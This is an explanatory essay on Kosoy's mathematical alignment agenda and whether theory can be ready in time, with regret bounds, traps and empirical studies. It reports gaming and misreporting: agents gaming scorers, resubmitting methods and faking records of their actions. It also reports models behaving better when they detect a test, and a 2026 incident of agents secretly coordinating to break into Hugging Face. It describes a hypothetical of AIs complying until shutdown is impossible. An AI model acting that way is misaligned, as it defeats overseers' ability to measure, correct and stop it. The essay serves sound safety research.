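# Can a mathematical theory of alignment be ready in time to matter for deep-learning systems?

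## The learning-theoretic agenda and the question of timing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes AI alignment as the problem of creating agents that behave as their user wants. The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that tries to solve this problem with mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy, who came to AI safety from a mathematics degree and a career in software, started and leads it. She believes that nobody can reliably align AI stronger than humans without a rigorous theory of what agents are and how they learn.

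Her position is a form of theory-first alignment, the view that researchers should work out the mathematics of aligned agents before anyone builds AI stronger than humans. The main alternative is the empirical approach, which is to train a system, test it, correct it, and apply the lessons to the next one. The companies that build the strongest AI mostly work this way, and they are not waiting for a theory. So the agenda has to produce a theory in time, because even a correct one will have little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

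### How developers build AI now

Nearly all of today's leading systems come from deep learning, which trains neural networks. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on some data and measures how wrong the output is. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, a huge number of times, and engineers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand.

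Engineers choose the design of the network, but they have found most of the details by trial and error. Kosoy made this point in an interview with Will Petillo from about the end of 2023. One of Kosoy's examples was ReLU, a function inside the network that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. It displaced a smoother function, the sigmoid, because networks worked better with it, and nobody has fully explained why. Researchers have found recognisable algorithms inside trained networks, but according to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), there is also no mathematical account yet of how that internal structure relates to the way networks handle new data.

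*Learning Theory*, a research page from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely on new data. This can happen when the inputs change, an adversary writes a worst-case prompt, the reward signal turns out to be wrong, or human oversight fails.

### A small agent

Kosoy defines an agent as a system that learns a model of its world and uses the model to plan towards goals. Learning theorists describe agents with a few terms, which a toy example can introduce.

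Suppose a delivery cart in a warehouse can take either the left or the right corridor on each trip. Its reward is one point if the corridor is clear and zero if it is blocked. The cart's environment is the rule that determines how likely each observation and reward is after any sequence of actions. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far, such as "always go left" or "change corridors after every blocked trip".

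The cart starts out ignorant of how often each corridor is clear. Its designers have given it two descriptions to consider:

| Description | Left clear | Right clear | Initial weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% |

The hypothesis class consists of A and B. The prior, listed in the last column, is the set of weights the cart assigns to the descriptions before it receives any data.

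On these numbers, the left corridor has a 78% chance of being clear (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) and the right one 62%, so the cart goes left. Suppose it finds the corridor blocked. The chance of that was 10% under A and 50% under B. Multiplying these by the initial weights gives 0.07 and 0.15, and rescaling to sum to one gives about 32% for A and 68% for B. The right corridor is now more likely to be clear, at 77% against 63%, so the cart switches to it.

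The arithmetic is correct, but the cart can still fail its owner. Its reward counts clear corridors but not the people walking in them, and a smarter cart would only collect the same reward faster. Both descriptions may also be false, for instance if a forklift driver watches the cart and parks wherever it went last. Or one corridor may end in a stairwell that the cart can enter but never leave. Much of the agenda is about general versions of these failures.

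### AIXI

Kosoy starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI does what the cart does, but without the cart's limits.

Its hypothesis class contains every computer program that could generate the agent's observations and rewards in response to its actions. Its prior is the Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor: a program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A description of the world that takes 100 bits therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 110. Write V(π, p) for the total reward that policy π would collect if program p were the true environment. AIXI is then the policy π that maximises

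Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · V(π, p)

where the sum runs over all the programs. In words, it is the policy with the highest expected reward when simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. Learning comes built in, since the best policy will react to observations that rule some programs out.

No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses take arbitrarily long to produce their next output. Others loop forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones (the halting problem). The number of hypotheses doesn't by itself rule AIXI out. Kosoy explained in the interview that efficient algorithms can already pick the right environment from an exponentially large set, provided that each environment in the set is simple enough. Limiting the programs' running time gives an agent that a computer could run in principle, though it would typically still be hopelessly slow.

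AIXI is also not safe. Kosoy called it "perfect" only to mean that it is the most powerful algorithm one could imagine, under certain assumptions. Someone would still have to give it the right utility function (a numerical score for outcomes; reward is one way to supply it), and she described that as a hard problem in its own right.

### What the agenda sets out to do

Kosoy first set out the agenda in 2018. On 19 April 2023 she published a restatement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which largely kept the philosophy but changed the priorities somewhat. The aim is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and machines. With such a theory, researchers could write down a model of an AI design and its surroundings and prove that the design is aligned within that model. If they could not prove this, they could rely on a well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers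 do. Kosoy is clear that somebody must still check that the model's assumptions hold for the actual machine.

Not every AI system is an agent, but Kosoy has two reasons to study agents. The risks that worry her come from systems that model the world well and plan towards the wrong goals. She also thinks the remedy has to be an agent, because she wants aligned AI strong enough to defend people against unaligned AI. A program that does nothing would be perfectly safe, but it would not protect anyone. Somebody who wanted only a safe and useful assistant could settle for a less demanding target.

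The restatement lists five key problems, each a respect in which AIXI falls short of the theory she wants:

1. Computational resource constraints: real agents have limited computing power, and the priors for which fast learning algorithms exist are too poor to describe the real world.
2. Frequentist guarantees: AIXI does best on average over many possible worlds, but people live in one world and need an assurance about how the agent will do there.
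3. Value ontology: AIXI's goals concern only what it observes, while a person can care about things out of sight, such as how many people suffer from malaria.
4. Cartesian privilege: AIXI prefers simple descriptions of its own inputs, whereas physicists prefer simple laws for the world itself, which can produce very complicated patterns on any one retina.
5. Descriptive agent theory: AIXI is an ideal, and researchers also need a way to tell which real systems are agents and what goals they have.

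Guarantees usually take the form of a regret bound, a proved limit on how much reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. The cart's stairwell and forklift driver both make such bounds hard to get. The stairwell is a trap, a situation an agent can enter but never leave. The driver creates a nonrealizable setting, in which the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class. Kosoy regards this as normal for any learner, and wrote in the abstract of a talk at the University of Sydney that almost every real-world phenomenon outside toy problems lies beyond what a learning algorithm can effectively consider. Her answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions. It is the best-known part of the agenda, and people often mistake it for the whole.

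Readers tend to ask what each of these problems has to do with alignment. Kosoy replies that any aspect of intelligent agency people do not understand is a problem whether or not the AI they build has it. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If the AI does have it, its builders do not know how or why, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target that they are likely to miss when they cannot explain the mechanism.

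The argument is weakest on how closely a system must match human values for the result to be acceptable. Today's language models learn from human writing, and if that already brings a system close to human values, the result could be good even if nobody understands the mechanism. Kosoy grants that human data helps, but doubts that the benefit survives in a system that plans far better than any human, since the data contains no examples of such planning.

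Few people work on the programme. Kosoy is research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and director of AI research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit. She is also a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, where she is doing the same research for her thesis. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated request for money to hire a third researcher, lists CORAL's team as Kosoy and Alex Appel. Funders have included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy's work before she could do it full time, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body. ALTER has also offered a prize for outside work on the agenda.

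### Three separate questions

Arguments about the agenda tend to mix three separate questions. Do developers need a mathematical theory to align AI stronger than humans, or will experiments be enough? Can theorists make a theory of agents apply to the deep-learning systems that companies are building? And can they finish it soon enough?

MIRI's history shows that one can believe a theory of alignment is needed without believing it can be ready in time. In an early technical agenda, MIRI argued that building an aligned smarter-than-human system requires more theory than building a misaligned one. It gave this as a reason to start work even if such systems were decades away. The argument also implies, uncomfortably for theorists, that a misaligned system will be built first unless alignment work gets a head start or someone slows the race. By Kosoy's account, MIRI has since turned to outreach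 and policy because its people believe too little time remains to develop the theory.

Kosoy expected more time than they did. She added that a successful policy of delay would only provide more time, and that theory would still be the best use of it. In the 2023 restatement, she was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda leads to a solution but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time.

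How much time the theory needs depends on what people mean to do with it. In the interview Kosoy described three paths to impact:

- A joint theory with deep learning. Somebody works out why deep learning succeeds, or at least finds strong conjectures about it, and combines the result with the theory of agents to draw conclusions about real networks.
- New algorithms. Researchers use the theory to build AI by some method other than deep learning, one they understand from the start.
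- Reasoning by analogy. Researchers show that a simplified algorithm is aligned, then build a practical system that resembles it. Deep Q-learning, a method for training game-playing networks, stands in this relation to plain Q-learning, which has a mathematical theory.

A fourth use would be in guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs in which a verifier checks an AI's behaviour against a safety specification, relative to a world model. A theory of agents might help people write the specification, which has to define precisely what counts as safe.

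These routes do not all need a finished theory. One LessWrong reviewer of the restatement, *The Learning Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, thought the agenda far more likely to give other alignment researchers useful tools and warnings than to produce a provably aligned AI. The reviewer is married to Kosoy and thinks well of the main plan, so hostility is unlikely to explain the estimate. Partial results could come years before the full theory, though they would guarantee much less.

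### Two senses of "dangerous"

The timing question also needs a deadline. "Before AI becomes dangerous" can mean before an AI system can cause real harm outside tests or, in a stronger sense, before it can defeat human defences altogether.

Kosoy's case against trial and error depends on the stronger sense. Developers can still find and fix the fault in a system that does limited damage, but, as Kosoy told Petillo, they get no more trials after a failure that kills everyone.

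In late 2023, Kosoy predicted that the weaker kind of danger would give very little warning of the stronger. She thought the obvious evidence would be AI systems that escape confinement, break into computers, copy themselves or manipulate their operators, and that people would see such things only when it was almost too late. If she is right, the two deadlines nearly coincide, and there will be no time to start on a theory after the first serious incidents. If years separate the deadlines, developers who rely on the empirical approach can learn from real failures while the stakes are still bearable, and theorists have those years to work as well.

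## Whether experiments alone can show that a stronger system is aligned

When developers find and correct a fault in an AI system, they learn something about that system. They still have to judge how the next one will behave, and Kosoy thinks that testing cannot settle this without a theory behind it. Put in order, her argument has four steps:

1. Experiments measure the systems that exist now. Developers need to know about later systems, which will differ in size, design and surroundings.
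2. Behaviour can change abruptly somewhere between the two.
3. Without a theory, nobody can tell where the change will come.
4. A capable system may behave well only for as long as people are able to stop it, in which case good test results would look the same whether or not it was aligned.

Suppose a system does nothing harmful in 1,000 test tasks. If its true rate of harmful behaviour were 0.3%, a clean run that long would happen only about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so its developers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. That may not be good enough, since a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful acts in a million tasks. More importantly, the calculation assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks and that the system in use is the one they tested. If the developers change the model or give it new powers, the figure no longer applies. According to *The Learning-Theoretic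 Agenda*, results would have to carry over to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms.

Kosoy worries that a trend can hold right up to a phase transition, the point at which a system passes into a different regime. Someone who measured water only between 20 and 90 °C would see it expand smoothly and have no reason to expect steam. She told Petillo that empirical models of AI predict one step ahead and miss the cliff three steps away. Developers may also switch to a different algorithm, and then the old trend would not cover the new system.

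Kosoy used climate science to explain what a theory would change. Climate scientists also have to predict conditions that nobody has measured, and their estimates of future warming have wide margins of error. But physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If scientists had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue indefinitely about whether one caused the other. She thinks AI researchers are in roughly that position.

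The last step is different because the system itself produces the change. Kosoy imagines AI systems that go along with people's wishes because they know that people can still shut them down. People gradually hand over the economy to them, and one day shutting them down is no longer possible. Capabilities could grow smoothly the whole time. Smaller steps between generations would not help much, because the important change is that people lose the ability to stop the system, and no experimenter can safely run a test in which people really can't stop it.

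If all four steps are right, developers are missing something that experiments cannot give them, but mathematicians may not be able to supply it either. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made this point in a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay in which Kosoy had counted him as a supporter of theory. He agreed that nobody can solve alignment by adjusting weak, safe systems and hoping that their behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. But he did not expect solutions on paper to work either, and wanted people to stop and find ways to make humans more intelligent first.

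### What a theory would add

Kosoy compares the theory she wants with cryptography. For some encryption schemes, cryptographers can prove that anyone able to break the scheme could also factor very large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but mathematicians have long looked for a fast method and none has published one. With the proof, users can judge the scheme by a single, clearly stated assumption, which experts can try to disprove, rather than by every detail of its design. A theory of agents would do the same for an AI design. Researchers would have a proof and a list of assumptions instead of a chain of plausible steps, each of which might hide a mistake.

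She acknowledges that the comparison with cryptography is limited, since a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. She expects that checking whether a real AI system meets a theorem's assumptions may require knowledge from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. That work is partly experimental. Cryptographers also have an easier target because they can say exactly what breaking a code means, while a formal definition of an aligned agent is still one of the agenda's unmet goals.

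Kosoy's comparison with thermodynamics requires less of a theory. An engineer who knows what heat, work and entropy are can think better about engines without calculating anything, and Kosoy expects a theory of agents to provide a similar vocabulary. This seems right, but it is a weak argument for doing the theory first. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Engineers could improve engines by trial and error because a boiler explosion killed only the people near it, and everyone else could learn from the accident. Kosoy's argument that theory must come first therefore also depends on the claim that an AI failure could leave nobody to learn from it.

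She also thinks theorists can make progress without waiting for data. She told Petillo that algorithms are mathematical objects, so people can study them mathematically, and that existing science may already contain the facts about the world that the theory has to assume. This is in some tension with her remark in the same interview that deep learning works because the real world has certain general properties, which nobody yet knows how to describe. If so, at least one important assumption is missing, and experiments on networks are an obvious place to look for it.

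Kosoy wants theory to work alongside experiments, not replace them. Theorists would suggest which experiments are worth running, and experimenters would give theorists new phenomena to explain. She complains that alignment research has too few theorists for this exchange to happen.

### Two procedures

In December 2023 Kosoy contrasted two ways of reaching aligned AI. Each ends with an AI defence system, which would protect people from unaligned AI or prevent anyone from building it. She favours the conservative procedure:

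1. Stop as much other work on AI capabilities as possible.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of agents until it yields alignment methods that deserve high confidence. Where there is a choice, leave the results that would help people build more powerful AI until last.
3. Design and run experiments that would do very little harm even if the theory were wrong or its assumptions failed.
4. If the experiments reveal a problem, return to the theory.
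5. Otherwise run more ambitious experiments in the same way, until the defence system is ready.

The incrementalist procedure is her description of what safety-minded people at the leading companies say they are doing, and amounts to the empirical approach written out as a loop:

1. Find an advance in AI capability by any means, including trial and error.
2. Find a way to align the new system, preferably one that should also work on stronger systems.
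3. Check the result with experiments and with interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a network.
4. If the check fails, go back to step 2.
5. If possible, deploy a defence system with the capabilities now available.
6. Return to step 1.

Both procedures use experiments, and in both, researchers return to an earlier step when an experiment goes badly. But while alignment remains unsolved, researchers following the conservative procedure have an unfinished theory, whereas those following the incrementalist one have already built a new and more capable AI system.

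One of Kosoy's three objections to the incrementalist procedure concerns secrecy. After a company discovers a new capability, others may learn how it works and build on it without waiting for anyone to align it. She doubted that companies could prevent this, since they publish many technical details, their employees move to other firms, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce. Theoretical results can leak too, but turning one into a dangerous system usually takes a lot of further work.

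This is a reasonable worry about a race between companies, though it has little to do with what experiments can show. It is also awkward for Kosoy's own side, because the conservative procedure begins by stopping nearly everyone else, which would take even more political control than keeping a secret. Kosoy answers that if the attempt to stop others fails, the theorists at least have not been building the dangerous systems themselves. That limits the harm they do, but an unfinished theory would not protect anybody from the companies that carried on.

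Kosoy's objection about measurement was that developers cannot check whether a system is aligned without knowing what they are checking for. She suspected that companies used an economic criterion, counting an AI as aligned if it did what its designers intended closely enough to be a profitable product. A system that cooperates only while it has to would meet that criterion. She thought that developers could not complete even one round of the loop without interpretability tools able to detect any unintended motive, and that they would then need an independent way to know that the tools worked. As evidence that companies were not really following the procedure, she pointed to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and hallucinations. Companies had patched these faults without a general solution and gone on to build stronger models.

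She also expected progress to be uneven. A new kind of design could make existing alignment methods useless, or a sudden gain in capability could produce an AI stronger than any that people knew how to align. Her reasons were partly theoretical. In the *Critical review* she wrote that humans seem to have several key algorithmic properties that the AI of the time lacked, and that adding them would probably bring spurts of progress. She kept the details to herself, so outsiders can't assess this argument. She also admitted that few large and unexpected innovations had occurred since laboratories took up the incrementalist procedure.

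Defenders of experiments hope to learn a lot about how networks generalise while they build stronger ones. In the *Critical review*, Kosoy conceded that they would learn something but worried that, unless development stopped, they would not learn enough in time. On that reading, experiments can teach people about stronger systems, and the disagreement is over how quickly.

### The case for experiments

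Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views Kosoy was reviewing, complained in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky conflated two claims. The first is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. The second is that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Someone can accept the first claim and still expect to learn a great deal from experiments.

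Christiano also expected AI to improve gradually, with each advance adding a little and coming into wide use before the next one built on it. If so, developers only have to extrapolate from one generation to the next, taking new measurements each time, rather than from a chatbot directly to a superhuman planner.

Risk still accumulates over many small steps. Suppose each new generation had an independent 98% chance of being as well aligned as the one before. After twenty generations, the chance that nothing had gone wrong would be about 67% (0.98^20). Developers can prevent this accumulation only if they notice when a generation has gone wrong and repair it, so the case for small steps depends on how reliable their measurements are. Kosoy's objection is also most serious on this point.

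Some laboratory researchers want to study how to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) propose a forecaster, a model that would learn to predict the failures of generation N+1 from what people knew at generation N. It would learn from earlier generations, whose failures are already known. If it worked, developers would have some warning of where behaviour was about to change, without needing a theory of agents. The forecaster is so far only a suggestion for future work. It would also have trouble with the case that worries Kosoy most, a system that waits until nobody can stop it, because history contains no example of one.

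Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Kosoy says much the same about theorists. To ease the shortage in empirical work, Wen and colleagues built AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on one alignment problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. They found that the agents did better than human researchers. Developers can give this kind of work to thousands of agents when the experiments have a clear score.

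Theorists choose which failures to model, but a real system can also fail in ways that nobody had thought of. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that increasingly sophisticated behaviour in recent tests had forced laboratories to rethink some of their safety assumptions. Theorems about agents also rest on assumptions. If a theorem states that an AI is aligned provided its user learns in a certain way, only observing users can establish whether they do.

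Companies have begun to test earlier in development. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. This incrementalist loop is more careful than the one Kosoy criticised in 2023, when it seemed to her that the only standard was a profitable product.

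One reader who replied to her account of the two procedures objected to the emphasis on mathematics. The reader argued that the conservative procedure combines two separable choices, going slowly and relying on proof, and that only going slowly is obviously connected to safety. The reader thought machine learning, AI design, computer science and psychology would be more useful for aligning AI, however long the work took. These fields all use mathematics but do not depend heavily on rigorously provable statements of their problems. The reader also doubted that mathematics could take anyone "all the way from atoms to human values", or that a precise notion of agency would help much with a system someone had built.

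A second reader asked whether the habits of those fields showed that aligned AI needs no more rigour than they have, or only that the fields are not yet mature enough to produce more. The first reader conceded that the practices of other fields are not evidence either way, which left only the claim that the preference for mathematics rests on intuition. Kosoy had already answered such critics by arguing that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at the theory before trying anything else. That is a good reason to fund theorists, but it does not show that a slow programme based on machine learning and psychology would do worse.

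### How well experimenters can fix known failures

Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the empirical approach. They asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce each of ten well-known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's findings. They read the literature, wrote a short paper on each proposed method before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

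The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, the score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Training that raises a model's honesty from 60% of cases to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across tests, so a poor result on any one test lowers it sharply. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and a method that fails to improve the result on one of the tests scores zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules excluded any method that made the model measurably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

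According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The more relevant results for Kosoy's argument come from conditions the agents had not trained for:

| What changed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A test that the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Open-ended conversations in which another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour | The chosen method did better in almost every case |
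| A model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Repeating the training preserved the gain on the unseen test |
| Only one test to optimise instead of several | The improvement did not carry over to other tests |

These are real but modest extrapolations, made without any theory of agents. The failure with a single test also suggests that a fix is more likely to generalise if developers have to satisfy several quite different tests.

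The researchers repeated the training on each larger model and then measured it, showing that a training recipe found on a small model also works on a bigger one. If testing a bigger model were itself dangerous, developers would need to predict its behaviour without testing it, which the researchers did not do.

In an experiment closer to the real problem, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full procedure, reached 72%. So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least on the ten failures the researchers measured. However, the two models were very close in strength,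 scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of capability.

The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it first looks. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents' best method was also chosen from roughly 150 attempts, while the study's 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

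Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can only improve scores on tests that exist, so the approach can't address failures that are new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and a monitor caught them largely because they wrote down what they intended to do. The study weakens the claim that results cannot carry over to new tests and somewhat larger models, but it provides no evidence about systems that behave well only while people can stop them.

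### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Experiments on hidden misbehaviour bear more directly on that possibility. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The researchers measured covert actions, which are easier to observe than scheming itself. Examples include breaking a rule and hiding it, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to recall and reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting.

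After training, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. This would look like success to a developer following the incrementalist loop, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the test. The models' written reasoning mentioned more often after training that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it.

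This supports a central part of Kosoy's objection to measurement, since it shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it classifies its situation as a test. But it falls well short of her scenario. The researchers did not find a model that was waiting to misbehave until nobody could shut it down, and a model may behave better in a test for many more ordinary reasons. The researchers also had no theory of agents to guide them. They suspected that awareness of tests was distorting the results, varied that awareness, and measured the effect.

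Their method depended on models that reason in readable English, and future models may not. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and found it more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, but its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A better score is less reassuring when developers are less able to find out why the model earned it. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the model's safety documents, dismissed broad conclusions about alignment drawn from numbers on everyday tasks, whether by OpenAI or Anthropic.

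### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

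In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she got wrong at the start. She had expected a few separate escapes, not one enormous joint effort. She had assumed that the agents were trying to steal answers, and had not expected several channels of forbidden communication. Nor had she expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The investigators learned only on their second-to-last day that agents had been working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

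Those on the empirical side see this as a clear case of a real system revealing problems that specialists had not foreseen. Kosoy's restatement calls for theorists to work out guarantees about groups of interacting agents, but OpenAI had no such theorem to draw on. Experiments had offered a hint. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

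The same finding supports Kosoy's argument, because it means that tests of single agents can mislead developers about groups. Her claim about abrupt change also gains some support. According to Cotra, the typical known case of cheating six months earlier was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers, so hundreds of agents cooperating looks like a jump. But it is hard to tell how much of the jump came from the models and how much from their circumstances, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and an unusual number of hopeless tasks gave them a shared reason to cheat. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's unanswered questions include whether such misbehaviour emerges suddenly, whether anyone can trace it to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedies would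 deal with the causes.

The investigation also showed how difficult measurement becomes at this scale. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent under study had faked part of the record, though only in small ways. This damaged some of the evidence people need to learn from failures.

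The incident is less informative about good behaviour that lasts only while people can intervene. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and Cotra says they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. She thinks they could easily have hidden more if they had been concerned with human investigators. She fears that later agents will be, and that people may not get another warning this clear. Kosoy had counted breaking into computers among the signs that would appear only when it was almost too late. Cotra's view is close to that. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though she offers this as one investigator's impression.

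OpenAI responded as the incrementalist procedure requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some of its training, strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and restarted its large training run on 28 August under stricter requirements. How much the company learned depends on the answers to METR's questions about causes. If the new controls only make this kind of attack harder, whatever disposition produced it may remain and could appear in other behavior in the next generation of models.

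Companies also do not agree on when a result is bad enough to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue. The two companies had different models and different evidence, so both may have been right. But neither had an accepted standard for how much evidence of alignment is enough, and a theory could supply one.

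### What a failed test can catch

Suppose a company tests a new model, finds that it does not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised, and delays the release to work on it further. The fourth step of the incrementalist procedure calls for this. An earlier version's passing result would do no harm, because the company tested again instead of relying on it.

Such a case would favour the empirical side, since the tests would have revealed the problem before release. But they would have revealed it only because the model misbehaved while the company was watching. If the model had stayed within its limits during every test and ignored them afterwards, the company would have approved it under the same procedure.

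## What a guarantee about a learning agent says and where it fails

Passing a test gives evidence about the situations the testers tried. Learning theorists want statements that hold in every environment of a stated class, including those where nobody has tried the agent. Most such statements are bounds on regret.

### Regret

Suppose an agent takes T steps in some environment and collects the rewards r₁ to r_T. Let V* be the average reward per step of the best policy for that environment. The agent's regret is

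Regret(T) = T · V* − E[r₁ + … + r_T]

where E stands for the expected value. If description A of the warehouse is true, the best policy is always to go left, which earns 0.9 points a trip. A cart that can expect 850 points from 1,000 trips has a regret of 900 − 850 = 50.

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this number for every environment in the hypothesis class. If the bound is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For example, a bound of 5√T allows a total loss of up to 50 over 100 steps, or 0.5 a step, and up to 5,000 over a million steps, or 0.005 a step.

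A guarantee like this rules out very little early on. If A is true, a cart that tosses a coin before every trip loses 0.2 points a trip on average, and the bound allows an average loss at least that large for the first 625 trips. The bound also limits the total loss but not when it happens, so over a million trips the cart could fail 5,500 times in a row and still stay within it.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly between a fixed number of options whose average rewards never change. The algorithm scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus of 2√(ln T / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and takes the option with the highest score. A corridor that the cart has tried 25 times gets a bonus four times as large as one it has tried 400 times. Taking the highest-scoring option either earns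 the agent a high reward on average or shows it that the score was too high, and the bonus shrinks with each try. With K options and rewards between −1 and 1, the regret is at most 8√(K · T · ln T) + 3K. No algorithm can do much better in general, because for every policy there is some environment in which its regret is at least √(K · T)/10.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses regret bounds to define learning, so that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Theorists can then use a regret bound to determine which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs. She sees a hint of some very general bound in human history, because people evolved under pressure to gather berries and run away from lions, yet they can also write software and design rockets.

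### Traps

Suppose one of the two corridors ends in a stairwell, and the cart cannot see which. The stairwell is at the end of the left corridor in environment 1 and the right corridor in environment 2. A cart that falls in earns nothing after that, while a cart that takes the other corridor on its first trip earns one point on every trip from then on.

If the cart goes left first with probability p, its regret is p · T in environment 1 and (1 − p) · T in environment 2. The two add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. No learner can have low regret in both environments, because it gets evidence about which one it is in only after a wrong move has become permanent.

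Most theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which is false in a world with cliffs. The assumption is especially awkward for this agenda because Kosoy's main argument against trial and error is that some AI failures would be impossible to undo, and a standard regret bound gives no information about those failures.

One could ask only for the best average result under the agent's prior, rather than a good result in each environment. That goal makes sense even with traps, but according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The problem remains NP-hard even when the agent considers only a few hypotheses, all of them deterministic.

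Other agents also create traps, because they have memories. An AI caught lying to a user can't restore the user's trust by reversing its earlier actions.

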